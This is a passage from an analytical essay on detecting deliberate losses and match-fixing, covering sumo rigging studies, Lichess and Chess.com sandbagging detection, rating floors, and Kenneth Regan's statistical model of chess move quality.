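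Duggan and Levitt say that if all the excess wins are due to rigging, half of the bubble bouts on day 15 are crooked. The calculation assumes that the wrestler on the bubble always wins a rigged bout and wins an honest one half the time. If *r* is the share of rigged bouts, then

win rate = *r* + (1 − *r*) / 2 = 0.5 + *r* / 2

An excess of 25 percentage points means *r*/2 = 0.25, so *r* = 0.5. Duggan and Levitt estimate the share at roughly 28% for day 14, 22% for day 13 and 10% for day 12.

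The estimate falls if effort explains part of the excess. Suppose a wrestler on the bubble wins 55% of his honest bouts because he tries harder. To win 75% overall, he would need 0.20/0.45, or 44%, of his bouts to be rigged. If he wins 60% of his honest bouts, the share is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%. The results for the clean wrestlers suggest that effort adds a few percentage points at most, so a share above 40% seems reasonable. The share would also be lower if wrestlers mainly bought the bouts they expected to lose, because each rigged bout would then add more than half a win.

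Even a rigging rate of the full 50% wouldn't show that any particular bout was rigged. Suppose 50 of 100 bubble bouts on day 15 are rigged. The wrestlers who need the win take all 50 of those and half of the 50 honest ones. A third of their 75 wins are then honest, and the results alone don't distinguish these from the rigged ones. This example also assumes a far higher rate of rigging than one would assume for sandbagging in chess or golf.

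Following one wrestler over his career helps a little. Suppose he has faced ten opponents who were on the bubble when he was not, and lost to eight of them. An honest wrestler in even bouts would lose eight or more about 5.5% of the time, and one who threw half of such bouts would do so about 53% of the time, a likelihood ratio of nearly 10. But the data cover 281 wrestlers, and if all of them were honest and had fought ten such bouts, about 15 would have a record that bad. An accuser would also have to allow for opponents who tried harder.

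Duggan and Levitt can measure the excess because they pool thousands of bouts, but pooling hides which wrestlers were responsible. Bouts between two wrestlers the insiders didn't name show an excess of 18 points, so Duggan and Levitt conclude that most of these wrestlers were probably corrupt too, but nobody could tell from that figure which ones. Wray Vamplew, describing the research for Playing Pasts, likewise writes that such data can reveal possible patterns of match-fixing but not individual instances.

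### Sumo after 2000

If wrestlers rig bouts because the eighth win is worth so much, they should stop when it is worth less. *Corruption in Professional Sumo* (Dietl, Lang and Werner, 2010) reports that the extra reward for the eighth win disappeared between 2000 and 2003 and then came back. The suspicious results also faded and returned. According to Playing Pasts, wrestlers with an eighth win at stake won 13% more often than expected in the five years up to January 2000, hardly more than expected from March 2000 to May 2003, and 9% more often from then until November 2006. The drop in their win rate when they next met the same opponent was 10%, almost nothing and 13% in the same three periods.

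The change in bubble wins alone would be poor evidence of rigging, because wrestlers also have less reason to try hard when the eighth win is worth less. The drop at the next meeting is better evidence, because effort never explained it. It is less certain that the rankings caused the change. Hori and Iwamoto doubt this, because they don't think the importance of the eighth win changed that much. Wrestlers may also have been afraid of getting caught, since Itai made his accusations in early 2000, just before the suspicious results stopped.

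Non-statistical evidence of rigging emerged in February 2011. The Japan Times' *match throwing final nail in sumo coffin* (2011) reported that police investigating illegal bets on baseball had found messages on several wrestlers' phones suggesting that they routinely bought and sold wins. The sumo association had always denied this practice. CBS News' *Sumo Tripped Up By Bout-fixing Scandal*, an Associated Press report, said that the messages implicated as many as 13 wrestlers and mentioned prices of hundreds of thousands of yen, or thousands of dollars, per bout. One wrestler reportedly described how he would attack and how he wanted his opponent to fall.

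RNZ (2011) reported that by the middle of the month, at least 14 mid-ranking wrestlers had been accused, and three had admitted to fixing bouts and trading wins. The association cancelled its spring tournament, the first cancellation in more than half a century. The wrestlers' messages show that they made the kind of deal Duggan and Levitt had inferred from the results of wrestlers' next meetings. But the messages can't confirm what happened in the 1990s, because these wrestlers were fighting a decade after Duggan and Levitt's data end.

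Hori and Iwamoto compared results before and after the scandal. The table shows the excess wins of wrestlers on the bubble in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. It again excludes the four highest ranks.

| Day | January 1989 to January 2000 | March 2000 to January 2011 | May 2011 to July 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27.2 (2.3) | 10.9 (2.5) | 6.8 (7.4) |
| 14 | 16.9 (1.8) | 6.8 (1.9) | −0.7 (5.8) |
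| 13 | 14.5 (1.9) | 6.6 (1.9) | 3.4 (5.2) |
| 12 | 10.7 (2.2) | 3.8 (2.1) | 7.3 (5.6) |
| 11 | 5.7 (2.9) | 4.6 (2.4) | −0.1 (6.7) |

They conclude that statistically detectable rigging almost disappeared after the scandal, though they add that wrestlers may have become better at hiding it. That caveat deserves more weight than the conclusion, because the last column covers only eight tournaments. Its day-15 figure is compatible with values from about −8 to 21 points. This range excludes the level of the 1990s but includes the 10.9 points of the decade before the scandal, so the test could have missed rigging that continued unchanged.

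*Yaocho update* (Gould, 2011) reports that an investigative committee named 23 people on 1 April 2011, despite lacking concrete proof in several cases. The association told 19 wrestlers and one stablemaster to retire and banned three others for two years. It also claimed rigging was an entirely new problem.

Hori and Iwamoto checked whether the men the committee punished had suspicious results in the years from 2000 to the scandal. When two of these men met in the last three days of a tournament, the win rate of the one on the bubble was about 20 percentage points higher than expected. When only one wrestler in the bout was later punished, the excess was about 12 points. The committee seems to have picked a group that was more involved than average, but these results can't establish any one man's guilt, and some of the men were contesting their punishments in court. Between two wrestlers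 who escaped punishment, the excess was still 4.5 points, three standard errors above zero. Either the committee missed some of the men who were fixing bouts, or trying harder raises the win rate of wrestlers on the bubble by roughly that much.

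## Online games: catching deliberate losses automatically

Economists could use sumo's ranking rules to identify the bouts a wrestler had a reason to lose. But a player on a chess website can benefit from losing at any time, because a loss lowers her rating and the site matches players by rating, so her next opponent will be weaker. Chess.com's *What is a Sandbagger?* mentions players who lower their ratings only to face weaker opponents, with no tournament in mind.

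The sites also have too many games for people to review closely. *The Board Report* (2026), a quarterly summary from Chess.com, counts 2.6 billion games in the first three months of 2026. That is about 29 million a day, so a rule that wrongly flagged one honest game in 10,000 would raise 2,900 false alarms daily. According to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026), Chess.com received 1,043,289 reports about players in June 2026 and closed 148,623 accounts for unfair play of all kinds. An earlier post, *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month*, put the site's fair-play team at 30 people. With a team that size, each member would have had about 35,000 reports to read in June.

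According to the same post, nearly 40% of the accounts Chess.com closes are at most two weeks old. A golf committee can call the club professional who signed a player's handicap form, but a two-week-old account under a made-up name has no such history to check. Sites therefore leave the first decision to software. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* describes a system that automatically detects sandbagging, first warning the player and then closing the account.

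### A rule that counts moves

The free chess site Lichess publishes its source code, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so anyone can read SandbagWatch, a file that looks for losses that may be deliberate. An early version, probably from 2021 or before, treated a loss as suspicious if the game ended within 6 turns (three moves by each player), or within 3 turns in atomic chess, a variant in which every capture blows up the pieces around it. The check ignored the position, the players' ratings and the clock.

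These limits spare some honest beginners. Scholar's mate, a trap that catches many new players, takes seven turns. In atomic chess, White can blow up the black king with a knight on the fifth turn if Black doesn't know the trick. Lichess may have changed the limits since.

A short loss triggers a warning that losing games on purpose will result in a ban. After a couple of short losses, the player gets a private message saying that they "MUST try to win every rated game". Bans seem to involve more judgment. In a forum thread, *Incorrect warning "Losing games on purpose will result in a ban."*, users expected a person to review the games before any ban, unless someone lost many three-move games in a short time.

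Lichess closed 82,000 reports of sandbagging or boosting in 2022 and 87,000 in 2023, according to its *Should I report this?* (Boosting is raising one's own rating artificially, for example by arranging to beat a sandbagger.) It flagged 25,000 accounts for these offences in 2022 and 20,000 in 2023. That is fewer than one account for every three reports, but that doesn't mean most reports were wrong, since several people may have reported the same player.

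### Honest losses in three moves

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, so players can't rely on memorised openings, and a natural-looking first move may leave something undefended. In the forum thread about the incorrect warning, a Chess960 player rated about 1700 resigned after a few moves against someone rated about 1900. The engine's initial evaluation showed the position as only two pawns worse for the player who resigned. Another user pointed out a continuation that traps the queen, though the player could get some material back for it. The engine's evaluation reached four pawns worse only after it had searched about 21 turns ahead.

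The resignation may have been hasty, but it wasn't strange. A 1700 player has an expected score of only 0.24 against a 1900 player at the start of a game. One user added that in a tournament, resigning a bad game gets you a new one sooner. That gives a player who badly wants to win the event a reason to resign early.

Lichess could have an engine check whether the player was losing when she resigned. This would clear many honest Chess960 players, but it would also clear the sandbaggers Chess.com describes who give away the queen before resigning, because they are losing by then too.

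Waiting for a second or third short loss before acting is a better safeguard, but it protects experienced players much more than beginners. Suppose an experienced Chess960 player honestly loses within three moves in one game out of 200 on average. Her chance of doing so at least twice in ten games is about 1 in 900. For a beginner who honestly loses that quickly in one game out of ten on average, the chance is about 1 in 4. Inexperience can explain all of the beginner's short losses, so a second one adds little evidence of intent.

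In *But I'm NOT sandbagging, I naturally lose at rated matches!*, one such beginner, katmusic2024, kept getting the private message even after deciding to stop resigning rated games. Other users looked through the games. In one, katmusic2024 thought for 18 seconds and then put a rook where a pawn could take it. In another, katmusic2024 took about two seconds to move the queen to a square attacked by both a pawn and a knight. A sandbagger might make the same queen move to disguise a deliberate loss. The users who replied mostly took the mistakes as genuine and gave advice on openings. Lichess had only sent a warning, but it had discouraged katmusic2024 from playing rated games and led to a switch largely to casual ones, which don't affect ratings.

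Faulty connections also cause false alarms. In *Accidental sandbagging*, mirolehtonen describes getting a sandbagging warning on Chess.com after repeatedly losing games that the site recorded as abandoned. He blames the site for disconnecting him while his internet was working.

Low effort is harder to classify. In *Lichess message about "Attempts to artificially manipulate..."*, a player was told in a message that he had clearly lost several games on purpose. He admitted giving up on some games, either because they had become boring or because he thought his opponent was much stronger than the rating of 1500 suggested. If that is true, he wasn't trying to lower his rating. But Lichess's definition of sandbagging includes drawing without making any effort, and Lichess demands an attempt to win in its private message. This makes sense for the next opponent, because a rating that is too low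 does the same harm whatever the reason.

### The losses it misses

A sandbagger can get past a rule based on game length by playing a fourth move. She can also play thirty good moves and then leave a rook undefended, let her clock run out in a winning position, or agree to a draw when she is ahead. Catching the lost rook requires judging the moves themselves, and Kenneth Regan's model of move quality in chess is an attempt to do that.

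Publishing the rule makes it easier to evade. Lichess has a similar rule against stalling, which means letting the clock run instead of resigning. In *Can we stop the threatening messages?*, a 62-year-old beginner who was only thinking complained of a warning after he spent 45.5 seconds on a move and then ran out of time on the next one. Another user had read the code and explained that the limit for that kind of game was 42 seconds. Someone else had already learned from the code that a quick random move before time ran out would have avoided a warning. A third participant thought the message shouldn't state the limit, because players would then stall for just under it.

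Chess.com's published signs can catch some deliberate losses that a rule based on game length misses. One sign, a run of quick resignations, is much the same evidence that SandbagWatch uses. Another, a string of losses just before a tournament, is suspicious however long the games are. But that sign doesn't help detect a player who loses on purpose to get weak opponents every evening, because her losses aren't timed to a tournament.

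The size of the drop may be more informative than either. If a player's rating falls 200 points below her strength, she should score about 76% against her new opponents, which pulls the rating back up. It will keep falling only if she keeps losing to people she should beat. Ignoring draws, an honest player rated 200 points below her true level would lose ten games in a row about once in 1.6 million tries. This assumes that she isn't ill or drunk and that her internet connection works. A faulty connection can make her lose at any rating, so it can also cause a large drop.

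Chess.com seems to use rating drops to screen tournament entrants. In the forum thread *Sandbagging, stallers etc pool*, the user TorNent reports that support staff told him that a check keeps out anyone whose rating is too far below a recent peak. He then found an account that had dropped 900 points by losing very short games over a few hours and had entered a tournament the next day. He filed a bug report in July 2024, and nine months later he was still finding accounts that got in after drops of up to 1,500 points. Another user replied that the restrictions do exist and that Chess.com still bans sandbaggers.

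The same thread discusses a Chess.com help page that says the site puts sandbaggers and stallers in a separate matching pool. This removes much of the reward for losing, since a sandbagger's weak-looking opponents will often be sandbaggers too. It also harms a wrongly flagged player less than a ban would, though an honest beginner in that pool would have a miserable time. TorNent objects that the pool does nothing if its members can still enter tournaments.

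### Rating floors

US Chess, whose members play in person, limits the reward in another way, with rating floors that stop a player's rating from falling too far below its peak, whatever the reason for the losses. A participant in an old US Chess forum thread, *Is sandbagging against the rules?*, said floors were probably the main tool the federation's office has against sandbagging.

The thread also shows why officials might prefer a tool that doesn't require proof of intent. A tournament director said that a few months before the World Open, a large prize tournament, a player rated above 1990 lost to opponents rated 1505, 1402 and 1332 and drew with a child rated 490. The Elo formula, again ignoring draws, puts the chance of the three losses at about 1 in 24,000. The director said the player had told him he was keeping his rating down for the tournament. The director filed an ethics complaint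 asking for a rating floor of 2000, and the committee ruled 8–0 for the player. Another participant in the thread said that two people had witnessed the conversation and that one gave a statement that didn't support the director's version.

A 1-in-24,000 result is weak evidence if someone picks it out after seeing many tournaments, and the Elo formula may be unreliable for such large rating gaps. Even so, these losses needed explanation. The committee may have been right that nobody had proved intent, but a rating floor of 2000 would have kept the player out of the lower sections without anyone having to settle what he said.

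Rating floors don't fully prevent sandbagging. A player who peaked at 1999 has a floor of 1700, so she can enter a section for players under 1800. If she is still as strong as she was, her expected score against a 1750-rated opponent is about 0.81. Winning a large prize raises her floor, but that doesn't help the players she beat to win it. One participant in the thread complained about this after two players once rated above 1800 tied for first in his section at the National Open. One of them had dropped below 1800 by losing to a series of players rated 1200 to 1300.

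Rating floors hurt players who have truly declined. A player with a floor of 1700 whose strength has fallen to 1500 through age or illness will average 0.24 points per game against opponents rated 1700, and she can't enter a section for players under 1600. Playing her also inflates her opponents' ratings. A 1700-rated opponent's expected score against her is 0.5, but he will average 0.76. With a K of 25, he gains about 6.5 rating points per game on average.

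Organisers can reduce the reward for losing deliberately without changing anyone's rating. The forum thread describes a World Open rule that limited prizes to $2,000 for anyone whose rating in the previous year had been more than 30 points above the section's limit. A player who had genuinely become weaker could still play people of her own strength, though she could win less money.

### Ratings that don't match the record

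A chess game produces a result and a list of moves, but many online games also record statistics on how well each player did during the game. Caplar, Suznjevic and Matijasevic (2013), in *Analysis of player's in-game performance vs rating*, compared these statistics with ratings in Heroes of Newerth, a game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero, try to destroy each other's base. They collected data on 338,681 active players in October 2012 and did most of the analysis on samples of just over 3,000, chosen to cover the range of ratings about evenly.

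New players started at a rating of 1500, and the minimum was 1000. A win usually added about 5 points and a loss subtracted about 5. A rule based on game length would have been little use here, because a team couldn't concede in the first 15 minutes. At 5 points a loss, lowering a rating by 200 would take 40 losses, or at least ten hours of play.

Most players had won about as many games as they had lost, as expected when the system matches them with equals. Caplar and colleagues noticed a few accounts that had won far more often than they had lost but were still rated below 1500. This should be impossible at 5 points a game, since a player with 200 wins and 150 losses would be at 1750.

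They attribute these accounts to players who arranged their teams so that a win earned them few points and a loss lost them many. If a win adds 4 points and a loss takes off 6, the player with 200 wins and 150 losses ends up at 1400. She can keep playing weaker opponents and winning most of her games.

This plausibly explains how the ratings got so low, but it is weak evidence of intent. The paper has no confirmed cases to check against, and someone who always teams up with much stronger friends may also gain few points for wins and lose many for losses without planning to. The paper also concludes that the kill-to-death ratio reveals intentional rating loss. Its results show that this ratio generally rises with rating, but they don't describe any low-rated accounts with a suspiciously high ratio.

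The method is promising because it estimates a player's strength from something other than results. In Heroes of Newerth, for example, actions per minute rose strongly with rating. An account rated 1300 whose owner acts as quickly as a typical 1800 player would deserve a closer look. However, a sandbagger who knows about the test can play slowly or let opponents kill her hero, and a fast player may have poor judgment.

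A high win rate on a new account may instead come from *smurfing*, in which a strong player opens a new account and beats beginners. Her rating is too low because the system has too few of her games to rate her accurately. She needn't lose on purpose, so a search for deliberate losses will find nothing. Chess.com treats both smurfing and sandbagging as rating manipulation, along with choosing the wrong skill level for a new account. To keep facing weak opponents, a smurf must eventually open another account or become a sandbagger by losing on purpose.

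Rating systems can deal with smurfs by adjusting the ratings of new accounts faster. In Heroes of Newerth, a player of 1900 strength needed about 80 more wins than losses to reach that rating from 1500. The developers tried to speed this up in December 2011, but Caplar and colleagues concluded that the problem remained. Lichess also starts everyone at 1500, but treats the figure as uncertain by 1,000 points either way, so early games can move it by several hundred points at a time. A strong player who is genuinely new to the site looks the same as a smurf, and faster adjustment corrects both ratings without anyone having to tell the players apart.

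## Kenneth Regan's model of move quality in chess

When a player leaves a rook undefended after thirty good moves, a tester needs to know how likely she was to make that mistake honestly. Kenneth Regan's model estimates such probabilities. He built it to detect secret computer help, so he normally uses it to check whether a player's moves are too good for her rating. In principle, the same probabilities can also show that some of her moves are too bad for her rating.

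### From engine values to probabilities

The model contains almost no knowledge of chess. A strong chess program, or engine, gives every legal move in a position a value in pawns or *centipawns* (hundredths of a pawn), and the model combines these values with a few numbers that describe the player.

A move's loss is the best move's value minus its own, but Regan doesn't use that figure directly. Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, found that strong players lost almost twice as much per move when they were about half a pawn ahead as when the position was level. They thought it unlikely that masters play half as well when ahead. More probably, people notice differences in proportion to the size of the advantage. So they scale each loss. If the best move has value *v*₁, move *i* has value *v*ᵢ and both favour the same side, the scaled loss is

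δᵢ = |ln(1 + |*v*₁|) − ln(1 + |*v*ᵢ|)|

If the two values favour different sides, the model adds the logarithms instead. Going from a level position to one pawn down is a loss of 0.69 on this scale, while going from three pawns up to two pawns up is a loss of only 0.29.

The core of the model is a formula that turns scaled losses into probabilities:

pᵢ = p₁^exp((δᵢ/s)^c), with p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = 1

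Here n is the number of legal moves, pᵢ is the probability that the player chooses move *i*, and p₁ is the probability that she chooses the best one. The function exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Two numbers describe the player:

- *Sensitivity*, s, reflects how well she notices small differences between moves. Lower is better.
- *Consistency*, c, reflects how reliably she avoids large mistakes. Higher is better.

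For the best move, δ is 0 and the exponent is 1. For any worse move the exponent is above 1, and raising a fraction to a power above 1 makes it smaller, so worse moves are less likely. Only one value of p₁ makes all the probabilities add up to one, and a computer finds it by trial and error. (Regan, Macieja and Haworth print the formula with a stray minus sign, which would make bad moves more likely than good ones.)

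In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Regan and Haworth used the chess engine Rybka 3 to fit the model to games by players at various ratings. For players rated 2700, close to the world's best, they got a sensitivity (s) of 0.078 and a consistency (c) of 0.503. For players rated 1600, who are good club players, they got s = 0.165 and c = 0.431.

The third move has a scaled loss of ln(1.5), or 0.405. For the 2700 player, dividing this by 0.078 gives 5.2, raising that to the power 0.503 gives 2.29, and exp(2.29) is about 9.9. The probabilities add up to one when p₁ is 0.675, so the third move has a probability of 0.675^9.9, or about 2%.

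| Move | Value after it | Scaled loss δ | 2700 player | 1600 player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.00 | 0 | 67.5% | 58.7% |
| Second | −0.10 | 0.095 | 30.5% | 30.9% |
| Third | −0.50 | 0.405 | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Fourth | −2.00 | 1.099 | 0.000003% | 0.6% |

The two players choose the second move about equally often. The 1600 player is weaker mainly because she makes the half-pawn mistake five times as often and sometimes makes the two-pawn mistake. Multiplying each scaled loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of 0.037 for the 2700 player and 0.076 for the 1600 player.

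### How likely is a two-pawn blunder?

The table gives a 2700 player a three in 100 million chance of making the fourth move honestly. That figure is too low, because a player can also make a two-pawn blunder by accidentally picking up the wrong piece, which surely happens more often.

The prediction also depends heavily on the other legal moves available. Suppose the 2700 player has only two legal moves, the best one and the two-pawn blunder. With the same s and c, the formula now gives her a 6% chance of blundering. That may be reasonable if the blunder is a subtle trap, but it is far too high if the best move is simply to recapture a queen.

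Regan knows about this weakness. In *London Calling* (2018), a blog post about the model, he tested it on 10,289 moves from a tournament held in London in 1883. He set s and c so that the model matched the number of times players chose the engine's first choice and their average scaled loss. He then compared the model's other predictions with what the players did.

| Size of error | Predicted share of moves | Actual share |
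|---|---|---|
| Half a pawn or more | 6.90% | 6.56% |
| One pawn or more | 3.23% | 2.92% |
| Two pawns or more | 1.38% | 1.11% |
| Four pawns or more | 0.67% | 0.34% |

The model predicted about 142 errors of two pawns or more, and the players made 114. It predicted 69 errors of four pawns or more, almost twice the actual 35. Regan says the model also overpredicts large errors in other tournaments. He attributes this partly to obvious moves, where p₁ should be very close to 1 but the exponent doesn't easily get large enough to make blunders rare.

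This is still much better than Regan's first formula, a standard one in economics, in which each probability is a multiple of p₁ instead of a power. When he fitted that formula to how often the players in the London games chose the engine's preferred move, it predicted little more than half of their average loss.

The London figures are partly reassuring for someone investigating thrown games. If the model predicts too many blunders, it will on average make a blunder look less suspicious than it should. But that average covers a whole tournament, so an investigator can't use it to judge whether the model is right about one blunder in one position. The 3 in 100 million figure suggests that the model can also make a blunder look far more suspicious than it should.

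Regan announced an extended version of the model in *Predicting Chess and Horses* (2019). According to *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025), the notes for a University at Buffalo course on the model, it now also uses the values that the engine gives a move early in its search, before looking far ahead. A move that looks good at first but turns out badly is a likely trap, and the newer version sometimes predicts that a player will fall into it. In 10–20% of positions, it gives the highest probability to an inferior move, which the basic formula cannot do.

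### Agreement, average loss and IPR

Once the model has a probability for every move, it can predict totals for a set of games. Regan tests three:

- how often the player chooses the engine's first choice
- how often she chooses that move or another of equal value
- her *average scaled difference*, which is the average of her scaled losses

The model predicts the first total by summing p₁ over all her moves, and a z-score measures how many standard deviations the actual count is from that prediction. According to ECU Magazine (2025), a player rated near 2100 agrees with the engine Stockfish on about 50 moves in 100. If her moves are independent, the standard deviation over 100 moves is at most 5, so agreement on 40 gives a z-score of about −2.

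The moves in a game aren't quite independent, since a player who follows a bad plan for three moves makes three connected mistakes. Regan therefore widens the standard deviation. He chooses how much by using millions of random samples of his training games to make the z-scores follow the bell curve, as he explains in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024). But he adjusts the z-scores specifically to fit the curve's upper tail, where players who get help from a computer would be. A player who loses on purpose would be in the lower tail, where the odds attached to a z-score are less reliable.

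The training games are in-person games at normal speed from 2010 to 2019. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) says he grouped them by rating in steps of 25 points from 1025 to 2825, generally using games in which both players were within 10 points of the step. For each group, he chose the values of s and c that made the predicted totals equal the actual ones. This gives typical values for any rating.

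An *Intrinsic Performance Rating*, or IPR, reverses that process. It is a rating based on the quality of a player's moves, with no regard to whether she won. Regan, Macieja and Haworth first find the s and c that best fit her moves. They then calculate how much a player with those numbers would lose per move on a fixed set of positions from three world championships, and convert the result:

IPR = 3571 − 15413 × expected scaled loss per move

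The 2400 group's loss of 0.0749 gives an IPR of 2417. Using the same positions for everyone partly corrects for some players having had easier games than others.

Sandbagging can create a gap between a player's IPR and her results, but honest players also have large gaps. A player who agrees to draws in winning positions, or lets her clock run out when she is ahead, lowers her results but not her IPR. Yet when Regan and colleagues calculated IPRs for 31 players at the 2011 Canadian Open, five had IPRs more than 300 points above the ratings that matched their results. One had results typical of a 2260 player and an IPR of 2715. Regan and colleagues treat these gaps as ordinary variation, and the error bars are wide because there are only about 200 to 400 moves per player.

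The model also leaves out some of the moves that matter most. Regan and Haworth start analyzing each game at move 9, since players often make earlier moves from memory, and discard positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead. A game resigned on move three therefore contributes nothing. If a player gives away her queen on move 12, that move may count, but most of the later moves won't.

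### Karpov and Tal in 1979

Two players can get the same results while making different kinds of mistakes. Anatoly Karpov, then world champion, and Mikhail Tal, a former champion famous for his attacks, tied for first place at Montreal in 1979 with 12 points out of 18. *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (Regan, 2025) compares their moves using Stockfish. These values of s and c can't be compared with those in the four-move example, which used a different engine.

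| | Rating | s | c | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpov | 2705 | 0.016 | 0.307 | 2625 ± 155 |
| Tal | 2615 | 0.026 | 0.365 | 2730 ± 185 |
| Whole tournament | 2621 (average) | 0.041 | 0.385 | 2575 ± 50 |

Karpov has the lower s, which fits his reputation for collecting small advantages. Tal has the higher c, so the model predicts fewer large mistakes from him. Their exponents are equal at a scaled loss of about 0.42, which is about half a pawn in a level position if the scaling is the same as in the earlier formula. Karpov was better at avoiding errors smaller than that, and Tal was better at avoiding larger ones.

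The IPR ranges overlap, so the table doesn't show that Tal played better. The estimates of s and c are also not very reliable for one player in one event. Regan and Haworth note that the two trade off strongly against each other, so quite different pairs can fit the same games almost equally well.

### A weak player or a few deliberate blunders

A player who wants to lose could play slightly worse on every move, but it is simpler to play normally and make a decisive mistake once or twice. Here are two invented sequences of ten moves, with the loss on each in centipawns:

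| Player | Losses on moves 1–10 | Average | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker throughout | 30, 45, 20, 50, 35, 60, 25, 40, 55, 40 | 40 | 40 | 12 |
| Normal strength with two inserted errors | 0, 10, 5, 0, 180, 0, 10, 0, 5, 190 | 40 | 5 | 73 |

The median and spread of the losses distinguish the two players, although the average does not, because the second player usually finds excellent moves and incurs nearly all of the loss on two moves.

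The second player looks better on Regan's scaled average, though. If every move starts from a level position, the first player's average scaled loss is 0.33 and the second's is 0.24, because the logarithm shrinks large losses more than small ones. Someone looking for thrown games should therefore keep the unscaled losses as well.

Players in Regan and Haworth's 1600 rating group chose the engine's first choice 43% of the time, so many of an honest club player's moves lose nothing by the engine's evaluation, while some are large errors. A few blunders among good moves therefore won't be enough to stand out, and a suspected player's losses have to be compared with the usual spread for players of that strength.

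A mismatch between the model's outputs might indicate deliberate underperformance. Suppose a player rated 2100 makes four deliberate two-pawn blunders in 100 moves, each from a level position. Regan and Haworth's 2100 group chose the engine's preferred move 47.7% of the time and had an average scaled loss of 0.102. The four blunders would lower the player's agreement with the engine to about 45.8%, close to the 2000 group's 46.1%, but raise her average scaled loss to 0.142, worse than the 1600 group's 0.137.

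In the formula, this would probably show up as a good s and a poor c. At Montreal, Karpov tied for first with a much better s than the tournament as a whole but a worse c. A player's style can evidently produce a mild version of this pattern, so a tester should compare a player's games with her own earlier ones as well as with other players' games.

The errors should also come at moments that affect the result. Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, notes that losing a given number of centipawns means something very different in a winning position than in a level one, and measures mistakes by the expected points they lose. This measure suits thrown games better than centipawn loss, since a sandbagger who is a queen and a rook ahead gains nothing by giving up a pawn. Ismail also asks when a player could improve her score by deliberately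 playing a bad move, but, like the proofs about rating systems, this doesn't help against a player who wants a low score.

Another possible sign is an error of a kind the player doesn't normally make. An 1800 player who regularly spots attacks on her rook, and misses one only in games she benefits from losing, is more suspicious than one who goes wrong in a complicated endgame. *A Chess Firewall at Zero* (2016) classifies blunders by how deep an engine must search to detect them. Giving away a queen is detected almost at once, while subtler mistakes require a deep search. Regan has found that stronger players' major mistakes tend to need a deeper search, so shallow ones from a strong player deserve a closer look. But most mistakes by players at any level are visible at low depth, according to the University at Buffalo notes, so a single shallow blunder isn't strong evidence.

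A careful sandbagger could avoid all of these signs by playing slightly worse throughout. Online, she could even use the model to do this. Given the s and c of a 1600 player, it produces the probability of each move, and she could have a computer pick moves at those rates. Her losses would then look like those of a weak player.

### Honest reasons for playing well and then blundering

Time trouble produces much the same pattern as inserted errors. Many tournaments give players extra time after move 40, and Regan and colleagues found that average error rises sharply as that move approaches and drops back just after it. In 2025, Regan examined players rated 2000 to 2200 in a world championship for senior teams. Their IPR was 2175 overall but fell to 1540, with an error bar of 280, when they had three minutes or less left.

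Clock times can clear such a player or cast more doubt on her. If she makes her decisive errors with an hour left, time trouble doesn't explain them. But many game records don't include the time spent on each move. Investigators should also compare games played at the same speed, because Regan found that play was 240 points worse in rapid games than at normal speed, and 575 points worse in blitz games, where each player has about five minutes.

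Hard positions are another honest cause of weak play. The seniors played at a 2860 level when they took at most 30 seconds over a move, but at 1460 when they took five to ten minutes. This is presumably because they moved quickly when the right move was obvious and thought for a long time when they were in difficulty. A blunder after ten minutes' thought is therefore normal. A blunder played in five seconds with plenty of time left is less normal, though it could come from low effort.

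The model's expected loss in a position, which Regan calls its *hazard*, does not reliably show which positions are easy. The IPR is meant to allow for difficulty, so if hazard measured difficulty well, players would show about the same IPR in low- and high-hazard positions. Instead, the seniors played at 1635 where the hazard was at most half the usual level and at 2345 where it was at least double. Honest players therefore look far weaker than they are in low-hazard positions.

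The explanation may be that a position can be hard without an immediate threat. Regan's example is a game between Hans Niemann and Sam Shankland at the 2023 US Championship. Niemann had many unattractive choices and the crisis was still far off, so the hazard was low, but the position was difficult and he lost. A tester who used hazard to find "errors in easy positions" would wrongly suspect many people in his situation. A safer test would look at how the same player, or others with the same rating, handled similar positions.

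Regan gives no figures for fatigue or for *tilt*, the reckless play that can follow a frustrating loss. Either could cause a few terrible moves while leaving most of a player's moves at their normal quality. Fatigue should get worse late in a long game or event, and tilt should begin after a setback and fade with rest. Neither should depend on whether a loss benefits the player. But someone who loses a painful game the evening before a prize tournament might be on tilt just when a sandbagger would be losing on purpose.

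Inactivity makes the reference strength doubtful, because a player's earlier games show only what she could once do. A player who returns after five years may have become weaker on every move, which looks like the first of the two sequences, or may still understand the game well but overlook simple threats, which looks more like the second. If she is just rusty, she should improve as she plays more, whether or not there is a prize for players with low ratings.

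### No test on known thrown games

No published study appears to have tested whether move quality can separate thrown games from honest losses. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) reviews methods for detecting cheating, but these try to distinguish human play from engine-assisted play. In 2011, Regan and Haworth mentioned that their approach might help reveal collusion, but they did not test this. The idea that good moves with a few decisive errors in familiar positions may indicate a thrown game is therefore an inference from how the model works, and the pattern's false-alarm rate is unknown.

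In modolief's forum thread *"Intrinsic Chess Ratings" by Regan, Haworth*, Regan wrote in 2017 that his model gave reliable predictions for the best move or moves but lumped the rest together. That is enough to detect computer help, because a player who receives it makes too many of the best moves. Detecting deliberate errors requires accurate predictions for the other moves. The 2019 version improves the predictions, but that doesn't show how well it handles deliberate errors.

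A proper test would need games that players are known to have lost on purpose, along with honest bad results by the same people. Researchers could obtain the deliberate losses by asking players to lose convincingly. They would also have to decide in advance what counts as a decisive error and how many altered moves the test could be expected to detect. Regan has written a report on Li Haoyu, a player accused of losing deliberately, but one case can't provide an error rate.

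Regan has been reluctant to rely on move statistics alone even when looking for computer help, where he has far more data. In *The Crown Game Affair* (2013), he describes his policy of treating such results as meaningful only if there is other evidence against the player, unless the odds are millions to one. Similarly, under the rules of the international federation, FIDE, a z-score as low as 2.50 is enough when there is also evidence from the playing hall. For a thrown game, the equivalent evidence might be a message arranging the loss.

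## How many altered moves a sequential test can detect

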